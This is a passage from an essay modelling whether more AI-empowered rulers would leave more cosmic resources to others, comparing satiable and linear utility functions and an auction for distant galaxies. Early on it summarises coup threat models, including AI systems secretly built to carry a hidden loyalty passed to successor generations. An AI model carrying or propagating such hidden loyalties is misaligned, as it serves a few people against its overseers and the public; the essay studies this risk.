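# Satiable and resource-hungry values among a handful of AI-empowered rulers

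## A few rulers, advanced AI and the resources of space

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could allow a handful of people to take lasting control of the world. Those people would also be well placed to claim the matter and energy of space, and everyone else would then live on whatever the rulers gave them or left unclaimed. How well everyone else fared would depend on what the rulers wanted, and perhaps on how many there were. Having several rulers instead of one makes it more likely that at least one is generous. But if every ruler wants as much as possible for themselves, adding more rulers may not help anyone outside the group.

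In this discussion, a ruler is a person with a lasting, independent share of control over the world, backed by AI that obeys them. Because the share must be independent, a president and ten ministers who take the president's orders count as one ruler.

### How a few people could end up in charge

Even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to produce something to tax, and any of these groups can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how that dependence could end. The report is about AI that outperforms top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning and hacking, and can also run robots that replace soldiers and manual labourers. A leader who could staff an army and a civil service with such AI would no longer need human supporters.

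A head of state could seize power openly by insisting on AI that obeys the head of state. In one of the report's illustrations, officials rush to buy robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. The chief executive of an AI company could instead work in secret, ordering an AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successor, and eventually a military would deploy the result. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to seize power through planning, hacking and acquiring weapons.

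Forethought suggests that very fast AI progress might make the leading country so dominant that a successful coup there would, in effect, hand over the rest of the world too. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, is more cautious, saying there might still be a long path between seizing one institution and making all the important decisions. The guide also describes routes that need no coup. A company or country with a monopoly on the best AI might grow until it was richer than everyone else combined. Whoever first developed advanced space technology might claim resources beyond Earth and, if those resources were defensible, keep them indefinitely. If two or three such bids succeeded side by side, the world would have several rulers.

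Removing these rulers would be very hard. Strikes work only if somebody needs the labour, and uprisings work only if the people in them can muster enough force. AI could even replace the people who helped stage a coup. Human dictators die, but 80,000 Hours points out that a government run by AI could go on serving a dead ruler's values. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it would be feasible for an institution built on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to pursue a fixed agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It could do so if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The paper leaves open whether anyone would do this.

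The change would also weaken an ordinary reason for governments to look after their people. Healthy, educated, contented citizens work more, pay more tax and rebel less, so even a fairly selfish government gains from having them. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, that reason disappears, and people's welfare depends on what the rulers happen to want. People could still live well. Rulers who feel completely secure have less reason to jail critics, and AI might create so much wealth that everyone could live better than today's richest people do. But 80,000 Hours notes that this would happen only "if the powerful chose to allow it".

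This might not happen. AI might level off before it becomes this capable, competitors might catch up with whoever is ahead, and people who hold power now, including voters and the press, will fight to keep it. The question about the number of rulers is whether, if a few people did end up in charge, it would be better to have more of them.

### How much there is to divide

Cosmic resources are the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach and use. The supply is finite, even if the universe is infinite, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Nothing sent from Earth today could ever get beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit at 16.5 billion light years and estimates that about 20 billion galaxies lie within it, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

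Starlight gives a rough way to compare the solar system with the whole. The power figures below are Ord's, and dividing them gives the shares.

| Source of light | Power in watts | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches Earth | 2 × 10^17 | 5 parts in 10^30 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 1 part in 10^20 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 1 part in a billion |
| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10^46 | everything |

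One part in 10^20 is one part in a hundred billion billion. A ruler who took the solar system, or even the whole Milky Way, and wanted nothing further would leave essentially everything untouched.

The totals are upper limits. Reachable volume grows with the cube of distance, so ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, or around 20 million galaxies. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between the galaxies that it may be useless too. The estimates also assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant, and Ord warns that the limits could be very different if it does not. But the arguments about rulers depend on little more than the solar system being a negligible share of the total, which would remain true after large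 corrections to any of these numbers.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that launching a project to settle the entire reachable universe would be a relatively simple task for a civilisation that had already spread across many stars. If they are right, the resources needed would not stop a ruler from claiming distant galaxies, and a ruler who left them alone would do so mostly for lack of interest.

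Physically, there would be no great hurry. On Ord's figures, each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach for ever, or about one in five billion of those now accessible. But even at the speed of light, reaching half of the accessible galaxies would take up to 30 billion years, and an institution that lasted a few million years would be gone long before then. For a ruler to "own" the far galaxies, the institution would have to last closer to the trillion-year end of what *AGI and Lock-in* considers possible, or the ships would have to keep following the ruler's wishes without ever drifting from them.

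### Whom a ruler cares about, and how much that care can absorb

Economists and philosophers describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the person values it. For rulers who control galaxies, the important feature of this function is how the number changes as their resources grow. A ruler has linear values, also called resource-hungry values, if each extra unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last. A ruler has satiable values if a small part of cosmic resources would give them all, or nearly all, of what they want.

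Whether a ruler's values are satiable is a separate question from whether the ruler is selfish. People often treat the two as the same, which is reasonable in ordinary life because spending on oneself loses its appeal fairly quickly, while there is nearly always another person to help. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes the hopeful conclusion some draw from this, which is that if selfish wants are satisfied quickly and altruistic ones slowly or never, a sufficiently rich person with even a weak wish to do good will spend almost everything on it.

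Selfish wants can also be linear. Someone might value two thousand blissful copies of themselves exactly twice as much as one thousand. Others might want to own galaxies for the sake of having them, or want ever more shrines to themselves. Such wants are coherent. Forethought observes that today's billionaires provide little reassurance, since they give away only about 6% of what their wealth could plausibly earn in a year. Concern for others can also be satiable. A ruler might sincerely want every living person to be safe and prosperous, but have no preference about what happens to a galaxy ten billion light years away.

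Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of ruler.

| | Satiable values | Linear values |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Wants a very long and luxurious life, and is content with a few planets | Wants as many blissful copies of themselves as the universe can hold |
| **Altruistic** | Wants everyone on Earth to live well, and does not mind what happens in distant galaxies | Wants as many flourishing beings as the universe can hold |

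The linear altruist claims everything, as does the ruler who wants endless copies, because another galaxy is always worth having to both of them. The altruist uses the resources for others, but these may be beings who do not exist yet, in numbers that dwarf the population of Earth. A person alive at the time of the takeover might be a very small part of what such a ruler cares about. A satiable altruist, who is far less ambitious, might do just as much for that person.

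Real people are mixtures of the four kinds. Most have some selfish wants and some concern for others, and the balance may shift as they get richer or think longer about what they value. The four kinds still help us keep track of the assumptions behind an argument.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, an essay on how many people should share power, sorts rulers differently from this table, into three types. The "bodhisattva" is the linear altruist, who would use as many resources as possible for the good of others. This report calls this type the "altruist" from now on. The "easygoer" has satiable values that are easily met and does not mind what happens to distant resources. The "rival", or rival claimant, has linear values and wants to use resources in a way that excludes the altruist's use of them. A rival need not be selfish. Someone who wanted to keep all of space pristine and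 free of human beings would obstruct the altruist as much as someone who wanted to fill it with copies of themselves.

### The two arguments

The case for having several rulers assumes that most people would be content with a small part of cosmic resources. If so, distant galaxies will go unclaimed or sell very cheaply, and a single altruist among the rulers could acquire nearly all of them and use them for the good of others. Nobody can be sure in advance who is an altruist, so each additional ruler raises the chance that the group includes one.

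The argument that adding rulers does nothing for everyone else starts from rulers who value every extra unit of resources as much as the last. Such rulers would never have enough to leave a galaxy unclaimed, so between them they would take everything. With ten rulers instead of one, each would get a smaller share, but there would still be nothing left for anyone outside the group.

Few authors have addressed this disagreement directly. *The value of moral diversity* comes closest, with a small probability model of the first argument, which Forethought credits to the philosopher Will MacAskill. It also concedes to the second argument that a few dedicated altruists no longer add much once more than about a tenth of rulers are rivals. *Convergence and Compromise* covers linear values more fully. In it, Forethought argues that rulers with different linear values would usually gain little by trading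 with each other, and that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. The texts on coups and lock-in explain how a few people might gain and keep power, but contain much less on how many rulers would be best.

Most of this work comes from one organisation, so agreement between the texts is weak evidence that they are right. The numbers in *The value of moral diversity* are guesses, and Forethought presents them as such. *The value of moral diversity* also assumes that the correct moral view is linear, and scores a future by the share of cosmic resources that altruists control. Even if every step of the model is correct, it doesn't establish whether the people alive at the time would be fed, housed and free.

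## What satiable and linear values ask for

Both arguments about the number of rulers depend on how a ruler's appetite for resources changes between a comfortable life and 20 billion galaxies. A utility function describes this through its marginal value, the amount one extra unit of resources adds for a ruler who already has x units. Marginal value can drop to zero, keep shrinking without reaching zero, or stay constant. These differences can be hard to see at the scale of a household budget, but they become very large at the scale of galaxies.

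### Five possible shapes

The simplest satiable ruler values x units of resources at min(x, T), the smaller of x and a threshold T. Each unit is worth 1 until the ruler has T of them, and further units are worth nothing. A ruler who wants one planet and has it has no reason to take a second, even if they would give up nothing to get it.

A bounded function is a more gradual version of the same thing. One example is x/(x + K), which rises towards a ceiling of 1 and is halfway there when x equals K. Its marginal value, K/(x + K)², falls towards zero but never reaches it. A ruler with this function would accept a second planet as a gift but wouldn't risk much to get it.

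Logarithms and square roots also have diminishing returns, but they have no upper bound. With ln x, marginal value is 1/x, and every doubling of resources adds the same amount, whether the ruler goes from one planet to two or from a billion galaxies to two billion. With √x, marginal value is 1/(2√x), and the ruler must quadruple their resources to double the value.

A linear function, x, has a marginal value of 1 throughout. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that an average star could support about ten billion people. If someone doesn't count one person's welfare for less because many others are happy too, and cares as much about later lives as earlier ones, then each extra star means about ten billion more good lives to them, and the last star is worth as much as the first.

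An average person today uses about 2,500 watts, counting all the energy in the economy. The Sun gives off about 10^23 times as much, and all the reachable galaxies together about 10^43 times as much. The last column shows, for each shape, what share of the total gain in value a ruler would already have once they held the Sun, if they went from an average person's energy supply to the output of every reachable galaxy.

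| Shape | Formula | Marginal value | Gain already made with the Sun alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | min(x, T) | 1 up to T, then 0 | All of it, if T is no more than the Sun's output |
| Bounded | x/(x + K) | K/(x + K)² | 99.9%, if K is a thousandth of the Sun's output |
| Logarithm | ln x | 1/x | 54% |
| Square root | √x | 1/(2√x) | 1 part in 10 billion |
| Linear | x | 1 | 1 part in 10^20 |

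So diminishing returns aren't enough to make a ruler satiable. A ruler with square-root values who owns the whole solar system has hardly begun.

Utility functions also describe which risks a person would accept, so we can use gambles to check whether a function's shape is believable. Suppose a ruler who holds the solar system could take a gamble that would either win them every reachable galaxy or return them to an ordinary person's life. With logarithmic values, they would accept if the chance of winning were above 54%, while with square-root values they would accept even at one in ten billion. Most people would think it mad to stake the solar system on those odds, which is a reason to doubt that a square root describes what they want at this scale, even if it fits their everyday spending well.

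Forethought describes easily satisfied rulers as people whose preferences have diminishing returns. This is too broad, because someone who values resources in proportion to their square root also has diminishing returns, but would keep taking galaxies as long as any were easy to get. A more reliable description is Forethought's example of a person who would like a good human society to fill the Milky Way and doesn't care much about the rest of the universe.

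### Satiable values in Bostrom's and Drexler's writing

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom left open whether people's appetite for resources has a natural limit. He wrote that today, extra material goods benefit people less and less once they have the basics, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. But he thought future technology might change that.

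Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put more emphasis on the limit, using the term "resource-satiable values". They are especially interested in values that have a little support, that nobody directly opposes, and that lose out today only because resources are scarce. A guaranteed income for everyone is one example. If world output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, which takes about six doublings, 5% of it could pay every person $40,000 a year.

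They argue that at that level of wealth, whether the rich are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. A poor state that gives away 0.1% of its output achieves little. An extremely rich state could use 0.1% to give everyone in the world an excellent life, and raising the gift to 10% might not matter so much. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity. They mention two ways to secure it, both of which bear on how many rulers there should be. One is to have many actors with different values, each with some real influence over the future, and the other is to make sure that at least one extremely powerful actor is slightly generous.

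In another of their examples, a planner cares mostly about consumers, who want cheap meat, and only a little about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. Once the country is rich enough, the planner starts to discourage it, and at extremely high levels of wealth, it hardly matters how much the planner cares about animals, as long as the planner cares at all. This result depends on an extra dollar mattering less to consumers as they get richer. If every dollar mattered equally to them, higher meat prices would hurt them just as much however rich they became, and a planner who cared only slightly about animals would never discourage factory farming.

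*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) applies the same thinking to all the resources a civilisation could reach. Here the rival claim comes from "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would benefit far more from each unit of resources than a human does. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2021) argues that such minds could come about in several ways, the most straightforward being through their sheer number. The *Propositions* compares giving humans everything with giving them 0.01% and leaving the rest to super-beneficiaries. It suggests that, from an ordinary human point of view, the 0.01% may be at least 90% as desirable as the whole.

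The *Propositions* don't specify a utility function, but we can test the candidates. Suppose humanity shares its portion equally and starts from today's energy use. With logarithmic values, 0.01% of everything gives each person about 88% of the gain they would get from 100%, very close to the figure in the *Propositions*. With square-root values, the same share gives 1% of that gain, and with linear values 0.01%. The proposal therefore needs people's utility to flatten at least about as fast as a logarithm, but not to reach a ceiling.

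The engineer Eric Drexler uses a logarithm to argue that abundance should make rivals less aggressive. In AI Prospects' *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, two actors divide resources that are about to grow, and Drexler compares a 50% share with a 90% share. If the total grows a thousandfold, he argues, either share is so much better than what the actors have now that the difference between them looks small.

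The problem is that on a strictly logarithmic curve, going from 50% to 90% of the total adds the same amount of value however large the total is. Drexler replies in a note that no single curve describes how people feel across such vast differences in wealth. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling it than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, though the two doublings are equal on a logarithmic curve.

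The argument is stronger when fighting is risky, a point Drexler also makes. Suppose each actor starts with half the resources and can either accept half of the new total or fight for 90%, and the loser gains nothing from the growth. If the total grows by only 50%, an actor with logarithmic values will fight when the chance of winning is above 41%. After thousandfold growth, the chance must be above 92%, because there is so much more to lose. For an actor with linear values, the same change raises the threshold from 29% to only 56%, so abundance discourages fighting much less. Drexler adds that some desires are satiable, which strengthens his case, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem however much there is to share.

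### One ruler with two wants

Most rulers would care about more than one thing, so the next step is to see how they would divide their resources. Suppose a ruler has an amount B to split between their own purposes, x, and other people, y, and values the result at

(1 − a) ln x + a ln y

where a measures how much the ruler cares about others. Moving one unit from themselves to others costs the ruler (1 − a)/x and gains them a/y. They keep moving units until the cost equals the gain, which happens when y = aB. The ruler gives away exactly the share a, however large B is. If a is 0.001, the ruler gives away 0.1%. Out of some 20 billion reachable galaxies, that is 20 million from someone who gives their own purposes 999 times as much weight as everyone else's.

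The share also stays the same if helping people becomes cheaper. If the cost falls by a factor of 100, the same gift from the ruler achieves 100 times as much.

This depends on both wants flattening at the same rate. In general, as resources grow, the ruler spends an increasing share on whichever want flattens more slowly. If the ruler valued their own purposes by a square root and other people by a logarithm, the share for others would shrink towards zero as B grew, although the amount would still rise. If these were swapped, almost everything would eventually go to other people.

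If a ruler's values are linear in both wants, the formula becomes (1 − a)x + ay. Each unit the ruler keeps adds 1 − a and each unit they give away adds a, no matter how much they have already spent. A ruler with a = 0.49 therefore gives others nothing, despite caring about them almost as much as about themselves, while a ruler with a = 0.51 gives them everything. This is the main difficulty with relying on epsilon-magnanimity. A small amount of concern secures a small share from a ruler with logarithmic values, but nothing from a ruler with linear values who even slightly prefers another use for the resources.

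Many people might have a satiable want alongside a linear one. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get* (2026) works through an example with the function

√x + 0.025y

Here x is spending on basics, such as food, shelter and luxuries for the ruler's own body, and y is spending on "self-sims", simulations of the ruler. The ruler has $100 trillion, a little more than the world's output in 2017. After the first $100 of basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2 × 10), or 0.05, which is twice what a dollar of self-sims adds. At $400, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2 × 20), or 0.025, the same as a dollar of self-sims. Beyond that, each dollar adds more when spent on self-sims, so the ruler spends $400 on basics and the remaining $99,999,999,999,600 on self-sims.

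Forethought's full example includes something that everybody values slightly, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. Each dollar spent on this adds 5 × 10^-12, or one five-billionth of what a dollar spent on self-sims adds, so the ruler spends nothing on it. A sole ruler has nobody to bargain with, whereas a large group of people with values like the ruler's might reach a better result by bargaining.

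The $400 follows from the weight of 0.025 on the linear want and isn't a forecast of living costs. If we call that weight c, the ruler spends 1/(4c²) dollars on basics, as long as they have that much. If the linear want is a thousand times weaker, the ruler spends $400 million on basics, which is still only 0.0004% of the total. If it is a million times weaker, the formula gives $400 trillion, which is more than the ruler has. The ruler then spends everything on basics, and nobody watching would suspect that they had a linear want.

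If the same ruler controlled the reachable galaxies, and economic output grew in proportion to energy, total output would be about 2 × 10^33 times the size of today's world economy. The $400 trillion for basics would be a negligible part of that, and the ruler would spend practically everything else on the linear want, even though it is a million times weaker than in Forethought's example. The marginal value of basics keeps falling as the ruler spends more on them, while the marginal value of the linear want stays constant, so with enough resources, additional spending on the linear want is always worth more. Someone could therefore rule the whole Earth for decades without showing any sign of the preference that would later determine how they used the galaxies.

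The object of a ruler's linear want then matters much more than its strength. Someone who had spent their life thinking mostly about their own comfort might devote nearly every galaxy to others, or to copies of themselves. A ruler with several linear wants will devote resources to only the strongest of them.

Doubt about whether such faint preferences exist limits how far the argument can go. In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought questions whether people have very weak preferences that are psychologically distinguishable from having none, and is sceptical of weights much smaller than a millionth of that given to a person's main preferences.

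 A want has to be strong enough for its owner to notice before it can guide a decision about galaxies.

### Which shape fits people

The best-studied evidence concerns income. Economists often assume that the marginal value of spending is proportional to 1/x^e, where x is the amount spent and a higher e means that extra dollars lose value faster as spending rises. Linear values have an exponent of 0, square-root values 0.5 and logarithmic values 1, and any exponent above 1 gives a function with a ceiling. Estimates for ordinary spending, based on surveys of life satisfaction or on how people save and insure themselves, are usually 1 or somewhat higher. Taken at face value, they suggest that what people want for themselves is satiable or close to it.

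But small errors in the exponent change the result enormously over this range. The table repeats the earlier comparison, from an ordinary person's energy supply to every reachable galaxy, for three similar exponents.

| Exponent | Worth an extra dollar loses when income doubles | Gain already made with the Sun alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 46% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 54% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 99.5% |

Distinguishing 46% from 53% requires very good data and survey answers that track how well off people really are. Present incomes are also far below the scale in question. Someone who spent a trillion dollars a year would be spending about 10^8 times the world's average output per person in 2017. The Sun's output is 10^23 times an average person's energy use, so on a logarithmic scale that spender would be only about a third of the way from an average person to a single star. Income data are therefore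 very weak evidence of how a ruler would value a second galaxy, even though they are good evidence of how one would value a second palace.

Bostrom and colleagues make a similar claim about power. They say most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's. That sounds true, but it rests on intuition, and people who end up ruling the world may be different.

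Charitable giving suggests that people divide their resources into fixed shares. Forethought claims that people very rarely change how much they give when they learn that some charities do vastly more good per dollar, which is what the logarithmic formula predicts. The formula also fits the small share that billionaires give away. If their selfish wants were nearly satisfied and their concern for others were linear, they would give away almost everything.

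There are other explanations, though. People may give out of habit, disbelieve the figures about effective charities, or get their satisfaction from the act of giving. Billionaires may keep their shares to control their companies. Forethought also suggests that a person might behave like a selfish person and an altruistic one who bargain and agree to split the budget in fixed proportions. If so, a ruler whose selfish and altruistic wants are both linear could still give a fixed share, and the all-or-nothing result would not apply.

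The evidence so far comes from people with present-day opportunities, and new technology could create new wants. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people might use vast resources to expand their minds and lengthen their lives, and that the value of doing so need not fall off sharply as they use more. A longer life alone would not make anyone want a galaxy. The energy the Sun will give off in ten billion years, if it could all be stored, would sustain one person at today's rate of use for about 10^33 years. A ruler would need more than one star only if they wanted a vastly larger mind or a great many copies of themselves. Long lives could still matter indirectly, because people have more reason to care about very distant benefits if they expect to be around to enjoy them, as Bostrom and colleagues note.

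Some existing wants may already be close to linear. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* has in mind people like Bostrom himself, academics in rich Western societies. People from other cultures have prized honour, conquest and having huge numbers of descendants. A ruler who wanted as many descendants as possible could use every galaxy. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* notes that economists have long assumed human wants are unlimited, and that an AI utopia would test this assumption. But unlimited wants need not be linear, since someone with logarithmic values also always wants more.

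Reflection could also change what rulers want. Forethought thinks most people today have diminishing returns to resources and don't care much about distant galaxies, but that they might develop more resource-hungry preferences after thinking about their values or satisfying their other wants. A ruler with everything they can use on Earth and an AI adviser always available to discuss philosophy would be well placed to do both. Nobody knows how often this would change their preferences. I expect most people's wants for their own comfort to stay satiable, so the main uncertainty is whether they would also take up a project that could use the resources of whole galaxies.

 

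Even if most rulers stay satiable, they may not keep most of the resources. Forethought expects people with diminishing returns to prefer safe holdings near Earth, and people with linear values to accept riskier claims on a larger volume of distant space, some of which aliens might already occupy. Both sides would gladly make that trade. In a group of nine satiable rulers and one with linear values, the nine could get everything they wanted while the tenth decided how nearly every galaxy was used.

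## Why several rulers raise the chance of a generous one

A ruler with linear values who ends up deciding how most galaxies are used could be an altruist or a rival claimant. The case for having several rulers starts with the greater chance that at least one of them is an altruist.

Let p be the chance that any given ruler is an altruist, and suppose that one ruler's values tell us nothing about another's. A single ruler is not an altruist with chance 1 − p. Two rulers both fail to be altruists with chance (1 − p)², and N rulers all fail with chance (1 − p)^N. The chance that a group of N contains at least one altruist is therefore

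1 − (1 − p)^N

If one person in ten is an altruist, the chance of having at least one altruist is 10% with one ruler, 27% with three, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Each new ruler adds less than the one before, because the group is more likely to have an altruist already. The second ruler adds 9 percentage points and the tenth adds a little under 4.

The rarer altruists are, the larger a group of rulers must be to have an even chance of including one. It needs about 7 rulers if one person in ten is an altruist, 69 if one in a hundred is, and roughly 6,900 if one in ten thousand is. Ten rulers who all rose through the same company would be less likely to include an altruist than ten chosen independently, since their values would probably be alike.

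Even if one of ten rulers is an altruist, that ruler has only a tenth of the power, and it isn't obvious why that would get them more than a tenth of the galaxies.

### An auction for the galaxies

One reason comes from MacAskill's model, which Forethought sets out in *The value of moral diversity*. The model divides rulers into altruists, rival claimants and easily satisfied rulers. Some rivals sound very much like altruists. They may also want a universe full of flourishing beings, but mean something so different by "flourishing" that hardly any mind would count as flourishing on both views.

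The model begins after an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI that improves AI. The rulers then hold an auction for the resources of space. Easily satisfied rulers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours. They have no interest in anything further away, so distant galaxies stay cheap, and altruists and rivals split them. If the group has B altruists and R rivals, who are equally rich on average, the altruists get

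B/(B + R)

of the distant galaxies. Forethought treats this fraction as the value of the whole future, compared with the best that could be achieved.

Suppose ten rulers have 100 tokens each. Eight are easily satisfied, one is an altruist and one is a rival. The eight spend their 800 tokens on the hundred nearest galaxies, which pushes the price to 8 tokens each. The altruist and the rival have 200 tokens to spend on about 20 billion other galaxies, so one token buys 100 million. For the price of one nearby galaxy, the altruist can buy 800 million distant ones, and so buys only distant ones. The altruist ends up with half of the reachable universe for a tenth of the tokens. If the rival were a ninth easily satisfied ruler, the altruist would get practically all of it.

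*Convergence and Compromise*, an earlier essay from Forethought, gives an everyday example of this. A multi-millionaire with a passion for Roman coins wants every coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. Most collectors would rather have the money, so the multi-millionaire could acquire most of the Caesar coins in existence while owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. The exceptions are coins in museums and those whose owners won't sell for sentimental reasons. This is possible because hardly anyone else wants the coins as much. If a second collector had the same passion and fortune, the first would get only half as many coins.

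### Conditions for the auction to work

The easily satisfied rulers have to be indifferent, or very nearly indifferent, to distant galaxies, because even a faint linear desire for them would give these rulers reason to put any leftover tokens there. The altruist's share would drop from 50% to 36% if each of the eight put 10 of their 100 tokens into distant galaxies, and to 17% if each put in 50.

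The assumption that altruists and rivals are equally rich matters mainly when more than one ruler bids for the distant galaxies. An altruist with a single token would get nearly all of them if nobody else bid, but only 1% against a rival with 99 tokens.

The rulers must also agree to hold an auction and let each buyer use their purchases as they like. If they decided by majority vote instead, Forethought warns, the majority could ban activities that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could argue that these laws ban the best goods money can buy. The eight easily satisfied rulers in the example would have no use for distant galaxies, but they might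 find the altruist's plans for those galaxies repugnant and could outvote the altruist.

Rulers might race for territory instead of auctioning it. An altruist would not necessarily be at a disadvantage, because they could expand about as fast as anyone else and build good societies once the galaxies were secure. But a race would reward whoever set off first, and easily satisfied rulers would get nothing for staying at home. They might prefer an auction because it would let them sell their claims for something they want.

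### The altruists' expected share

Forethought's essay describes what happens when there are so few rulers that the group probably has neither an altruist nor a rival, and when there are so many that it almost certainly has some of each. The formula below is not in the essay, but it follows from the same assumptions and covers any number of rulers.

Let q be the chance that a given ruler is a rival, so the chance that a given ruler is easily satisfied is 1 − p − q. The chance that all N rulers are easily satisfied is (1 − p − q)^N. In that case nobody bids for the distant galaxies, and the altruists' share is zero.

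Otherwise, at least one ruler wants distant galaxies. Pick any ruler who does. Altruists and rivals occur in the ratio p to q, so this ruler is an altruist with chance p/(p + q). The same goes for every other bidder for distant galaxies. On average, then, altruists make up p/(p + q) of the bidders, however many bidders there are, and they win that share of the galaxies. Multiplying by the chance that there is at least one bidder gives the altruists' expected share:

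p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

We can check this by hand for two rulers when p and q are both 0.1. There is a 0.01 chance that both rulers are altruists and a 0.16 chance that one is an altruist and the other is easily satisfied. In either case, altruists get everything. There is a 0.02 chance that one is an altruist and the other a rival, and then they get half each. Otherwise, altruists get nothing. Their expected share is 0.01 + 0.16 + 0.01, or 18%, which agrees with the formula.

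If there are no rivals, q is zero and the altruists' expected share equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of having at least one altruist, so any gap between the two is due to rivals. With ten rulers and p at 0.1, the group contains an altruist 65% of the time, but if rivals are as common as altruists, the altruists' expected share is only 45%.

| Number of rulers | Expected share if p = q = 0.1 | Expected share if p = q = 0.0001 |
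|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 24% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 34% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% |

Forethought uses the rates in the last column, 1 in 10,000 for both types, as its own illustration.

Both columns level off at 50% because a new ruler raises the altruists' expected share only when everyone already in the group is easily satisfied, which becomes less likely with each ruler added. If the group already has bidders, the gains and losses from adding a ruler cancel exactly across all the groups that might form. For example, a new altruist raises the altruists' share from nothing to half when the only other bidder is a rival, but a new rival cuts it from everything to half when the only other bidder is an altruist.

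### Why the average rises at all

The expected share rises even though adding rulers doesn't change the average proportion of altruists. If one person in ten is an altruist, altruists make up a tenth of the rulers on average, whether there is one ruler or a thousand. A lone ruler has only a one-in-ten chance of being an altruist, but an altruist who rules alone has all the power.

*Convergence and Compromise* argued that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. In the discussion under MacAskill and Moorhouse's post, a reader called OscarD replied that a small group is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of such people, so shrinking the group only makes the outcome more variable. More variation is bad on average only if the value of the future is a concave function of the altruists' share of power, meaning that the first tenth of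 power they hold adds more value than each later tenth. MacAskill answered that he and Moorhouse had meant to make this argument.

The auction produces this kind of curve. When there are no rivals, one altruist among ten rulers can buy nearly everything, and replacing the other nine with altruists would add almost nothing. If the ten rulers instead divided the galaxies equally and never traded, the lone altruist would have a tenth of them, and the rest would belong to people with no particular use for them. The altruists' expected share would then be p for any number of rulers, so having more rulers would bring no benefit.

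So the benefit of adding rulers comes from easily satisfied rulers giving up what they don't want. If every ruler is either an altruist or a rival, nobody does this, and the formula again gives p for any N.

Fin Moorhouse cautioned in the same discussion that moral views on which extra good things matter less and less usually don't treat bad things the same way, and that more rulers might also mean more people who do terrible things with their share. The auction model leaves out this possibility, because the worst a ruler can do in it is keep galaxies from the altruists.

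### How much extra rulers can add

A lone ruler gives altruists an expected share of p, and an unlimited number of rulers gives them p/(p + q). Dividing the second by the first shows that adding rulers can multiply the expected share by at most

1/(p + q)

When p and q are both 0.1, the limit is a fivefold increase, and three rulers are enough to get about halfway there. When both are 0.0001, the limit is a 5,000-fold increase, but getting halfway takes about 3,500 rulers.

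The second case is much less encouraging for a handful of rulers than it looks. Going from one ruler to ten raises the altruists' expected share almost exactly tenfold, but only from 0.01% to 0.1%. In 999 of every 1,000 groups of ten, there would be no altruist to bid for anything. If altruists are that rare, this effect gives people outside the group little reason to count on a council of ten more than on a single dictator.

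Adding rulers helps less if rivals are more common than altruists. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an altruist but one in 100 is a rival. With 100 rulers, the chance of having an altruist is 1%, and the altruists' expected share is 0.6%. With 10,000 rulers, the chance rises to 63%, but the expected share reaches only 1%, because any altruist has to compete with about a hundred rivals. Forethought notes that when rivals are much more common than altruists, the benefit of adding rulers stops at around 1/q rulers, where q is the fraction of people who are rivals (about 100 rulers in this example).

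Forethought's two essays point to different values of q. *The value of moral diversity* considers it plausible that rivals are about as rare as altruists, because both types can use vast resources and care what happens in distant galaxies and the distant future. *Convergence and Compromise* makes a rough guess that if 1 in n people is an altruist when they would be bargaining over resources, then altruists are about 10 in n of those with roughly linear values of any kind. It follows that about a tenth of all people have roughly linear values, so p + q is about 0.1.

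On that guess, adding rulers can multiply the altruists' expected share by at most ten. Ten rulers would multiply it by 6.5 and thirty by 9.6, so most of the increase would come early. If altruists were 1 in 10,000, even a million rulers would give them only about a thousandth of the galaxies, or half if their rivals were equally rare.

Neither figure comes from data, but the guess of a tenth is more relevant to rulers dividing up space because it allows for people becoming more resource-hungry as they get richer and reflect more.

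### How common altruists might be

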